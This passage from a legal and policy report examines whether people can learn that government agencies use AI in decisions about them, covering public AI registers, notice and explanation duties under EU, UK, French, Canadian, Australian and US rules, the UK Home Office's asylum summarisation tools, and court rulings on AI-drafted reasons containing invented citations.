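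The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined whether an ordinary person could find out whether an agency automates decisions. Its January 2026 report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, covers 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. In October 2025, staff searched each agency's website, its AI statement and the information it must publish under freedom-of-information law. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automating decisions.

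An agency with legal authority to automate decisions may not use it, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies what they did. Of the ten agencies that did not mention automation, it found outside evidence of automation at only one. That agency's AI statement said it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, while its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could be accurate, because a fee calculator need not involve AI, but a reader could easily conclude that the agency automated nothing. The OAIC therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning, which would also cover a scheme like Robodebt.

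### Stale entries

An annual list goes out of date as AI projects change. By the 2025 release, US agencies had retired 128 of the 543 matched uses that were in development in 2024 and 80 of the 584 that were already in operation. Agencies can update their own lists between releases, but the changes may not reach the combined file that the White House publishes.

The register entry for Hurricane Score, a Department of Homeland Security tool, changed substantially between 2024 and 2025. The department used the score in reviewing people's cases and acknowledged that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements. In 2024 it listed false positives and bias as risks and described a process for contesting an outcome. In 2025 it listed only false positives, dropped country of origin from the listed demographic inputs, and stated that the law ruled out an appeal. It retired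 the tool in July 2026. As Das and colleagues point out, someone who had read only the 2025 entry would not know that the department had described the risks and appeal route differently a year earlier.

A stale entry is particularly harmful to someone contesting an old decision, but an up-to-date register can also mislead them if it shows only the latest version. Suppose Marta was refused in 2024 and her adviser checks the register in 2026. The adviser needs the 2024 description of the model that scored her, but that description may have been overwritten.

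In Germany, neither platform has published a duty to update entries, a deadline for new ones or a review procedure. In their audit, Peljto and colleagues could not establish whether the platforms keep earlier versions of entries. Das and colleagues cite the audit as showing that they do not, but it did not establish this. In either case, readers have no clear way to see on the public site what an entry contained last year.

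### Who uses the registers?

Journalists, campaigners and academics use the registers. When the US Treasury released its 2025 inventory, FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, reported that the department's uses of AI had risen from 54 to 129 in a year, and that 61 of the 129 were at the IRS. Reporters needed the inventory to make that comparison, but they could not see the sensitive and exempt uses on the IRS's internal list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has used the federal inventories to document blank and inconsistent risk labels. Most of the academic findings in this section also depend on public registers.

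These readers are professionals who compare hundreds of entries. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single entry was useful to people who help individual residents in an unnamed Dutch city. The entry was for Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and helps caseworkers decide claims. The eight participants were four city employees, two people from the municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates complaints against the city) and two from campaign organisations. The researchers mapped the system from its register entry and other public documents. Six of the participants then marked what was missing or unclear in three-hour workshops.

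The entry left the ombudsman and campaign staff with unanswered questions. It said the city had completed assessments of data protection and fundamental rights, but gave no results. It also stressed that a caseworker always made the final decision. One campaigner noted that the entry could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decided, such as how much time they had or whether they had to justify disagreeing with Avola. An ombudsman employee said the register offered "the illusion of explanatory power". The ombudsman's office cared more about how a decision affected a resident than about how the software worked.

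The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. In response to a question about how it measured Avola's errors, the city had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The "yes" in the public register entry was accurate, since an assessment existed, but it was more reassuring than the assessment justified.

The study covered only eight people and one tool, so it can't show how registers work in general. Participants read the entry because researchers asked them to, so the study is evidence about how useful the entry was, not how often people consult registers. It included no welfare claimants, but if an ombudsman's staff could not get what they needed from the entry, Marta would be unlikely to manage alone. Other Dutch evidence suggests similar problems. Rotterdam's auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register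 was supposed to inform, and Nieuwenhuizen interviewed oversight bodies and watchdogs and found that the information was of limited use to them.

### The case for imperfect registers

Defenders of registers reply that much of the benefit comes before publication. Nieuwenhuizen's findings on public use were discouraging, but she also found that registration made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified, which law allowed it and how they were managing its risks. She called it a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". GAO similarly argues in the case of the IRS that an agency can't apply safety rules to a system its governance team doesn't know about. The search for missing entries led the IRS to start listing ID.me's AI, which also brought it under the agency's oversight process.

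They also point out that registers are young and run by people with few resources. Canada's register is barely a year old, and the government plans a second version by the end of 2026. In the US inventory, the share of entries that name a type of AI technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025. De Troya and colleagues ask critics not to dismiss such efforts as insincere, and note that the Dutch city voluntarily opened its internal documents to them.

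The argument about internal oversight is convincing, but it depends on somebody checking the answers. The IRS stopped reviewing entries when it lost staff, and a stock sentence pasted into 32 entries is poor evidence that anyone thought about each tool. The registers are new, which is a good explanation for missing systems and rough forms but a weaker one for the loss of information in the US, because Veterans Affairs had already supplied many of the answers it later left blank.

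### Proposed repairs

Das and colleagues propose that every AI use keep the same public identifier across releases, with links when an agency renames, merges or splits it. Old answers would stay visible, and a log would record changes to the questions. The German proposal behind the audit by Peljto and colleagues would similarly timestamp every piece of data and preserve earlier versions. Either design would let Marta's adviser find the entry that applied on the day of her refusal.

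Das and colleagues want agencies to give a reason whenever a use enters or leaves a high-risk category, including when it moves straight to "not high-impact". The agency would name the old and new categories, the office responsible and the evidence it considered, and state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. This would add a little work for agencies, since the requirement would have applied to 44 of the 272 matched uses that started in the rights or safety categories, plus those that moved into a high-risk category.

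They also want public files to distinguish unanswered questions from those that no longer apply, those the agency is still working on and those it has lawfully withheld. GAO suggests a simpler safeguard, making key fields compulsory when staff first submit an entry. That would prevent blank fields but could encourage more stock phrases. According to ADM+S, the Sydney researchers therefore want the Australian standard rewritten so that agencies can't formally comply without giving meaningful information, and want the government to consider consequences for agencies that don't comply.

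None of these changes would reveal a system that nobody has entered in the register. To find one, an agency has to search its own contracts and ask its suppliers. An IRS official who tested keyword searches of contracts told GAO that the method was feasible. Procurement staff were more doubtful, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants to buy without mentioning AI.

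## Must people be told when AI is used in their own case?

Marta could not learn from a register, even a complete one, that a model had scored her own claim. She needs individual notice, and whether the law entitles her to it depends largely on how much an official contributed to the decision. European data protection law reserves its strongest rights for people subject to solely automated decisions. Some other rules also cover AI that helps an official decide.

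*Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI*, a comparison of five jurisdictions by the British legal charity Public Law Project, recommends that public bodies notify people when an AI tool made or supported a decision about them. Public bodies would send the notice with the decision and, without waiting for a request, explain what the tool did.

Of the five roles AI could play in Marta's claim, only the last, deciding, plainly produces a solely automated decision. Scoring could also produce one if the caseworker always follows the score. If AI only searched the manual, summarised her file or drafted the letter, the agency would almost certainly say a person had decided.

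### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception.

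An organisation that makes such decisions must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. People can ask for the same information later under their right of access to their data.

If a caseworker signs off on the refusal, the agency can argue that none of these special duties applies. It still has to publish an ordinary privacy notice saying why it uses personal data, but the GDPR doesn't specifically require that notice to mention AI.

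The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay a loan and sold it to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

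The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The court worried about a gap in protection, because the bank made the decision without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, claimed to have decided nothing.

The ruling could help Marta if her agency bought its scores from a company and its caseworkers nearly always followed them. It is less clear whether it would help if they followed the scores in six cases out of ten, because the court set no percentage. Marta also can't measure this herself, because agencies rarely publish figures on how often staff depart from the recommendation.

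In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

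The court suggested that an organisation could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency might tell Marta, "Your monthly hours varied by more than 40%, and the system would not have flagged your claim if they had varied by less than 25%." She could check the 40% against her payslips. An agency can often produce an explanation like this by changing one input and running the model again, even if nobody can restate the whole model as rules. But the explanation doesn't show whether it is fair to treat irregular hours as suspicious.

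The Austrian case also dealt with trade secrets. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. However, Marta gets this explanation only if the decision in her case counts as solely automated.

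### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI that public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits or to help examine asylum applications. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. In Marta's case, the deployer is the benefits agency.

*Article 26* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Because the rule covers systems that "assist in making decisions", it applies to the scoring model even if Marta's caseworker thinks hard about every file. A separate directive on data protection in law enforcement covers police uses.

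The notice can be short. According to a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble) quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should include the system's intended purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out that right. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Marta could learn that the model's 80% score led the caseworker to open a fraud check, and that she was refused because two payslips were missing. But she would have to ask, and Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply.

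The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a person facing a solely automated decision would normally use the GDPR. Article 86 may have limited practical effect, according to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. But the cases left to Article 86 are important in government, because officials sign many decisions that AI has influenced.

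A bigger limit is that a provider may conclude that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The provider can't do this if the system profiles people, so Marta's scoring model would still count as high-risk. A tool that summarised her sixty pages might not, in which case the agency would owe her neither the notice nor the explanation.

A provider that exempts a system in this way must still register it. But under amendments adopted in 2026, the public entry no longer has to give the reasons for the exemption or list the countries where the system is on the market. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital rights groups and partners, objects that this makes it harder to check whether providers are classifying their systems correctly.

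### What the 2026 delay changed

The same amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), delayed many of the AI Act's duties. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses. Section 3 contains Article 26, so the duty to notify people was postponed too.

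The amendments didn't postpone two related duties. Article 49, on registration, is in Section 5 of the same chapter, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that dates the amendments don't address are unchanged, so both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026.

The EU AI Act's disclosure rules may have very little effect before December 2027 because of a grace period in Article 111(2). For high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, "this Regulation" applies only if their design changes significantly after that date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, and EDRi both treat 2 December 2027 as the relevant date for the listed uses. Read literally, the grace period therefore suspends Article 86 for every such system in use today, even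 though Article 86's own start date has passed.

This reading can be challenged because lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but didn't, and because the recital on the grace period is mostly about letting providers keep selling an unchanged product. But the phrase "this Regulation" has no exception for Article 86. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have also been postponed, so an agency could argue that it has no high-risk systems yet. Courts will have to settle the point, perhaps when an agency refuses to give somebody like Marta an explanation.

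Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, when their grace period ends, even if a system's design never changes.

| Duty | Formal start for listed high-risk uses | Public-body system in use before 2 December 2027 and not significantly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |
| Registration by the public body (Article 49) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030, on a literal reading |
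| Explanation on request (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030, on a literal reading |

The original Act already set the 2030 deadline. The amendments made it apply to more systems by moving the cut-off for counting as an existing system sixteen months later. If Marta's agency switches on its scoring model in November 2027, it may not have to tell her about it until August 2030, but if it switches the model on in January 2028, it may have to tell her from the first day.

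The grace period can also cover an agency's copy that is newer than the cut-off, because the period applies to a type and model of system. If one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, later units with an unchanged design are covered too.

EDRi warns that this encourages providers to put systems on the market early. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) adds that some systems could stay outside the Act permanently. That could happen with private companies' systems, but the 2030 deadline rules it out for those intended for public authorities.

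The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that governments had not yet set up. These are reasonable grounds for postponing the duties on testing and certification, but weaker grounds for postponing notice, since an agency needs no technical standard to add two sentences to a letter. The agency does need to know whether its system is high-risk, however, and the official guidance on that is unfinished. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published a draft in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to produce the final version.

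Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the Commission will not open the EU database for registration until the second half of 2027. Public bodies that want to register now have nowhere to do it. Even after the database opens, entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a secure section that is closed to the public, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49*.

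### National rules

France required notice of partly automated decisions before the EU did. Under a 2016 law, an individual administrative decision based on algorithmic processing must say so explicitly, give the purpose of the processing, and tell the person how to ask for more information. On request, the agency must explain how and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where the data came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person's case. The law makes exceptions for secrets, such as those involving national security.

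Under French law, a solely automated decision is void if it omits the statement that an algorithm was used. A decision that an official made with an algorithm's help is not automatically void, so a person who discovers the omission may get an explanation while the refusal still stands.

France's Constitutional Council added two limits in 2018. An agency can't let an algorithm decide alone if secrecy prevents the agency from explaining how it works, or if the algorithm can rewrite its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The first limit applies before any decision is made, whereas the Austrian ruling has a court weigh a trade secret against the person's interest afterward.

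Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment. Departments must assess each system's likely impact and assign it one of four levels, and most of their duties increase with the level. The directive provides for plain-language notice before a decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards. Advance notice is unusual, and it is useful because a person can correct an error before it causes harm.

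The directive is government policy rather than a statute, and departments are the first to judge whether it applies. Researchers could not find Chinook, a visa-processing tool, in the national register, and Canada's immigration department has maintained that it neither uses AI nor makes decisions. If a department treats a tool as a way of displaying files, applicants are not told that it was used on theirs.

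The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions that Britain inherited from the EU. It allows more solely automated decisions than before, but keeps tight limits on those that use sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. When a significant decision is solely automated, the people subject to it must receive information about it and be able to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention.

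The Act defines a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement. This is better than a test under which a signature alone would count as human involvement. However, the Act doesn't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. When AI only assists with a decision, UK data protection law still contains no specific duty to tell the person that it was involved. Public Law Project had asked for such a duty in legislation.

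From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's federal Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The policy must list the kinds of information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help to make.

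This duty covers simple software as well as AI, so it would have applied to the Robodebt averaging. But it requires only a published general policy, which is closer to a register than to individual notice. Someone who received a Robodebt letter would have had to find the department's privacy policy, recognise the relevant category and guess that it applied to the letter.

In the United States, a federal memorandum of March 2024 required agencies to notify people when AI that affected their rights led to an adverse decision about them. In April 2025 the White House replaced it with M-25-21, which dropped the notification requirement. M-25-21 does require agencies to offer human review and an appeal for high-impact uses where appropriate, so a person can be able to challenge an AI-assisted decision without being told that AI was involved.

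The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, requires state and local agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The duty took effect in January 2026 and applies even when the use of AI is obvious. If Marta asked a Texas agency's chatbot about her claim, the agency would have to tell her that she was talking to a chatbot. This provision wouldn't require the agency to tell her about a model that scored her claim internally, even though the score would affect the outcome far more than the chatbot would.

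### The Home Office's asylum tools

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of a claimant's interview into a summary for the caseworker. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the countries people have fled. Both are built on OpenAI's GPT-4o language model. The Home Office says that the tools help caseworkers and that caseworkers still make every decision.

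Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports a six-month investigation. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it isn't neutral, but it drew its findings from government sources: answers to written questions from two members of Parliament, two ministers' letters and six replies to freedom-of-information requests.

The Home Office piloted the search and summary tools and published an evaluation in April 2025. It estimated that the summary tool saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool 37, a real benefit when people wait months or years for an answer. All asylum decision-makers had the search tool from July 2025, and all caseworkers had the summary tool from April 2026.

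The evaluation also found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or missing information, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. 23% of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries, and 5% were not confident in the search tool's accuracy.

The 9% figure is the share of summaries that were faulty, not the share of asylum decisions that were wrong. A faulty summary may leave out something unimportant, and a caseworker can go back to the transcript. But in the pilot, the faulty summaries were found and removed. In normal use, according to Open Rights Group, the only quality assurance is that Home Office experts check a small sample of the summaries. Between April and July 2026 they checked 0.3% of them and found a higher error rate than in the pilot.

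A sample of this size can help the Home Office estimate how often the tool fails, but it can't protect many claimants. If the tool produced 10,000 summaries and failed at the pilot's rate, about 900 would be faulty, and checking 30 summaries would find about three of them on average. The estimate would also be rough, because three errors in 30 checks would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

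In a hypothetical case, a man tells his interviewer that police arrested his brother in March and came to the house in April looking for the man himself. The summary of the interview includes the arrest but not the visit. The caseworker relies on the summary and refuses the claim because the man "has not shown that the authorities are interested in him". Neither the man nor his lawyer knows the summary exists, so he will probably conclude that the caseworker didn't believe him. His lawyer may then use the appeal to defend his honesty rather than to point out the omission.

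According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not tell claimants when it uses AI tools to summarise their case or the information about their country. Claimants would not find out from the national register either, since neither tool is in it.

The group published a legal opinion it had commissioned in March 2026. The opinion concludes that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not following the government's AI Playbook, a guide for public bodies, and by not making the tools comply with domestic rules and international obligations. It also concludes that using the tools may breach data protection law if claimants can't correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data, and may not meet the public sector equality duty.

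The opinion was written for a campaign group and doesn't have the authority of a court ruling. The argument from the Playbook alone could be challenged, since departing from guidance isn't automatically unlawful if a department has a good reason. The point about correction seems stronger. People have a right to see and correct their personal data whether or not a decision is solely automated, and they can hardly use that right on a summary they don't know exists.

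The government's answers have not resolved these concerns. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office refused to give details of its staff training, its quality assurance tests or its prompts (the written instructions that tell the model how to summarise). It released its data protection assessments with parts blacked out, and has no plans for an independent audit. The group also says that letters from ministers and replies to information requests contradict each other on caseworker training, testing and the maturity of the tools. There may be good reasons to withhold some of this, but they don't explain why the Home Office couldn't tell a claimant that the summary exists.

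### Applying the rules to the asylum tools

Only UK law binds the Home Office, but applying the other rules to its tools shows how much the duty to tell people depends on how each rule defines when it applies.

| Rule | What triggers it | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | A solely automated decision with significant effects | No, if the caseworker's involvement is meaningful | No |
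| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A listed high-risk system that makes or assists decisions about people | Probably, unless the provider classes the task as preparatory | Possibly, with the same exception |
| France | An individual decision taken on the basis of algorithmic processing | Probably | Unclear |
| Canada | A system that assists or replaces an official's judgment | Probably | Unclear |
| Australia | A program that uses personal information to make a significant decision, or for something directly related | Probably, but only in a general privacy policy | Only if staff enter personal information |
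| US: M-25-21 | No separate duty to notify | No | No |
| Texas: 2025 AI governance law | A person interacts with an AI system | No | No |

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling would be hard to extend to the summaries. A credit score points towards yes or no, so a court can check how closely the bank follows it. A summary can determine the outcome by leaving out the fact on which the claim depends, but it makes no recommendation that a court could compare with the caseworker's decision. UK courts also don't have to follow the ruling, which came after Britain left the EU, although they may take it into account.

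A claimant in the UK could instead argue that a caseworker who reads only a faulty summary lacks the information to be meaningfully involved. The argument has some force but would be hard to prove. The claimant would need to know that the tool produced a summary, that the summary was wrong and that the caseworker didn't read the transcript. Individual notice would provide the first of these facts, so the claimant needs the notice to establish the right to it.

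If the argument succeeded, the Home Office would have a bigger problem than its failure to notify claimants. Asylum claims often depend on a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and UK law restricts solely automated decisions that use such data. The Home Office therefore has a strong legal reason to insist that its caseworkers make the decisions, and under the current rules that position also frees it from the special duty to tell claimants about the tool.

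The search tool is even harder to cover. It can answer a question about a country without processing data about any particular person, so a right based on personal data doesn't fit it. But if it wrongly reports that a region has become safe, every claimant from that region may be affected. Rules that apply whenever AI assisted a decision are more likely to cover this tool than rules that depend on whose data it used.

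A defender of the present arrangement could fairly object to announcing every spelling checker, since caseworkers have always relied on notes, colleagues and search engines without listing them in the decision letter. The objection is less persuasive for an AI summary of the claimant's own evidence, because the claimant knows better than anyone what was said in the interview. If the Home Office sent each claimant the summary before deciding and allowed a short time for corrections, it could get many more summaries checked than the three in a thousand that its own experts checked. Some claimants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to do this, and the extra step would use up part of the 23 minutes that the tool saves.

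## Does the duty to give reasons cover the use of AI?

A duty to give reasons legally requires an official body to explain why it made a decision. The duty predates AI and applies whatever tools the body used. If an honest explanation of why Marta's claim was refused had to mention the model that scored it, she wouldn't need a separate right to be told about the model. Courts have mostly not read the duty that way, except where an algorithm's output was itself the ground for the decision.

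English common law has no general duty to give reasons, as the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted in *Doody* (1993). But statutes require reasons for many decisions, and fairness sometimes requires them where no statute does. In *Doody*, the Home Secretary took advice from judges on how long each prisoner with a mandatory life sentence had to serve as punishment, then set the period himself without telling the prisoner what the judges had advised. The Lords held that a prisoner was entitled to the substance of that advice and to the Home Secretary's reasons for departing from it, because otherwise he could not tell whether there was a mistake to challenge.

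Writing reasons can also change the writer's mind. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court judge quoted an earlier remark that people with a judicial role often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. He also said that reasons show the parties that someone considered their arguments, help them decide whether to appeal, and make them more likely to feel fairly treated. A language model can write reasons that give the parties these benefits without the official doing the work that might have changed the decision.

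The usual English test of adequate reasons comes from *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004). A planning inspector had allowed a Romany woman in poor health to live in a mobile home on protected land, and the council complained that his reasons were inadequate. The House of Lords rejected the complaint. It held that reasons can be brief, but the reader must be able to understand why the official reached the decision and what the official concluded on the main disputed issues. A challenger must also show that the defect caused real prejudice.

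Canada's Supreme Court set a more demanding test in *Vavilov* (2019). An official had cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies, without addressing strong legal arguments against her reading of the statute. The court held the decision unreasonable. It said judges should look for a coherent chain of analysis that responds to the person's central arguments, and should not normally supply missing reasons themselves.

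Judges apply both tests mainly to the text that the official gave the person. A language model can write text that passes in less than a minute, so much depends on three other questions:

- Do reasons have to describe the method as well as the grounds?
- Do they have to be the reasons that actually moved the decision-maker?
- Who decided, if a machine did most of the work?

### Rulings from 2026

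The Quebec case is the fullest ruling so far on reasons apparently drafted with generative AI. A care home operator claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body in Montreal. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, and cited scholarship and judgments that did not exist. Under Quebec law, a court can't set aside an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and the judge rejected the argument that the time limit was contrary to public policy. The judge still set the award aside, because the parties were entitled to have the arbitrator they had chosen make the decision himself.

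The judge did not object to an arbitrator using clerks and research assistants or consulting colleagues, as long as the arbitrator remained responsible for the reasons. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), an award can also stand if AI played only a minor part. In this case, the invented sources were the core of the legal analysis. The case concerned an arbitration rather than an official decision under a statute, but the judge relied partly on a public-law rule that a body must exercise its own powers unless the law lets it delegate them.

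In August 2026 the Gujarat High Court in India quashed an order that cancelled a firm's tax registration (LiveLaw, *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order*, 2026). The tax officer, who was on probation, admitted using AI to draft an order and citing judgments that were irrelevant or did not exist (Thyagarajan, *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*). By then the firm had also been through an appeal within the tax authority, according to the dates in TaxGuru's *Faiz Enterprise Vs State Tax Officer (Gujarat High Court)*. Two days before the judgment, the authority told its officers across the state that they could use AI only as an aid. The court made those instructions binding, so an officer who ignores them risks punishment for contempt.

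In other cases AI was only suspected or did not determine the result. A South African labour commissioner relied on a judgment that did not exist when he let six former Post Office workers pursue dismissal claims. The judge thought the commissioner had used AI without checking it, but the ruling was void because the Post Office was in a rescue procedure that barred such claims (Broughton, 2026, *South Africa*). In the UK, a senior judge suggested that the Home Office may have used invented AI material to refuse asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, according to The Law Platform. The refusal letter cited a country policy note that appears never to have existed, though nobody has proved that AI wrote it.

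In all four cases, the judge had reason to suspect AI because a cited source did not exist. Had the model cited only real judgments, the judge would not have had that clue, even if the model had done just as much of the official's thinking. As models make fewer mistakes of this kind, courts will probably find fewer cases, but the decline will be poor evidence of how many officials let a model reason for them.

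In a rare Canadian case, the immigration department disclosed in the refusal itself that it had used generative AI. It had refused the applicant on the basis of job duties that her lawyer says AI made up. The refusal included a disclaimer that an officer had verified all the generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the *Toronto Star*. The department reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. The applicant could spot the false duties because she knew her own job. She could learn from the disclaimer that they might have come from AI, but its assurance that an officer had checked them was of little value.

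The most detailed evidence of how officials used a model comes from a US ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), on the termination of more than 1,400 humanities grants. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created, chose which grants to terminate in spring 2025. One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters total, and did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. Its explanation summarised the project and ended with "#DEI".

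DOGE staff wrote the termination letters and typed the signature of the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald. McDonald testified that he hadn't known about the use of ChatGPT, and he disagreed with several of its explanations when lawyers showed them to him. One version of the letter told grantees that their work no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", and did not mention ChatGPT or the question Fox had asked it.

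McMahon held that the terminations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no power to make them. She declined to rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute through which US courts usually enforce the duty to give reasons. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether an agency may let AI write its reasons, though her findings are useful evidence of what AI-written reasons can hide.

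### Grounds and method

Courts have generally required officials to state the grounds for a decision but not the method. A ground is a fact or rule that supports the outcome, such as "your income in March was above the limit". The method is how the agency reached the outcome, for example by using a search tool, a summary or a score.

In the leading Canadian case, *Haghshenas* (2023), a man blamed the refusal of his work permit on Chinook, the government's visa-processing tool. BC Injury Law quotes the judge as accepting that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence". But CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, reports that he held this to be "irrelevant", because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to judge whether it was fair and reasonable.

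This ruling rested on little evidence about Chinook. CILA notes that nobody explained to the court how it worked, and that the government did not rebut the applicant's description of it. If Chinook contains no AI, as IRCC's *CIMM* (2024) states, the court in *Haghshenas* ruled on the effect of AI in a case where none was used. The ruling is a weak guide to cases where a model does summarise a file or recommend a refusal.

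In one later case, the court dismissed concerns about Chinook as speculation because there was no "clear evidence" that it had replaced the officer, according to Mondaq. Applicants are unlikely to get such evidence if the department doesn't have to tell them what the tool did on their file. In *Mehrara* (2024), the court set aside a study permit refusal because the officer's reasons did not properly respond to the applicants, not because of the software. The legal scholar Paul Daly writes in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Administrative Law Matters, that the case entitles people to know "not much at all" about software.

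The Canadian cases do leave applicants one possible ground for challenge. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. A faulty AI summary could fit that description well, but the applicant would have to find out about it to challenge the decision.

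Courts have demanded much more when a calculation was effectively the ground for a decision. In Houston, Texas, a school district used scores from a private company's secret software to judge teachers, and could dismiss those who scored badly. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they could not reproduce their scores or meaningfully check them for errors. He reasoned that the company did not have to give up its trade secrets, but that the district would have to stop using secret scores for dismissals if they made a fair procedure impossible. The district then settled, so no court finally decided the claim.

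The highest Dutch administrative court took a similar view in 2017 of AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project will deposit on protected natural areas. Officials used the results to decide on permits. The court saw a risk that the software would be a "black box" to people on either side of a permit dispute, while the government knew how it produced the figures. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and without waiting for a request.

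Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled in 2019 on software that assigned teachers to schools across the country and sent some to distant provinces despite their stated preferences. In April the judges held that such an algorithm is in effect a legal rule, so the people affected and the courts must be able to learn who designed it, how it works, what it prioritises and what data it uses. In December they added that a supplier's wish for secrecy does not justify withholding this information, and that a human must be able to check the result and overrule it.

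France's Constitutional Council went further in its 2018 ruling limiting solely automated decisions (2018-765 DC). It required the agency to be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case. An agency would struggle to do this for a large language model, which is one reason to doubt that it could lawfully let such a model decide by itself.

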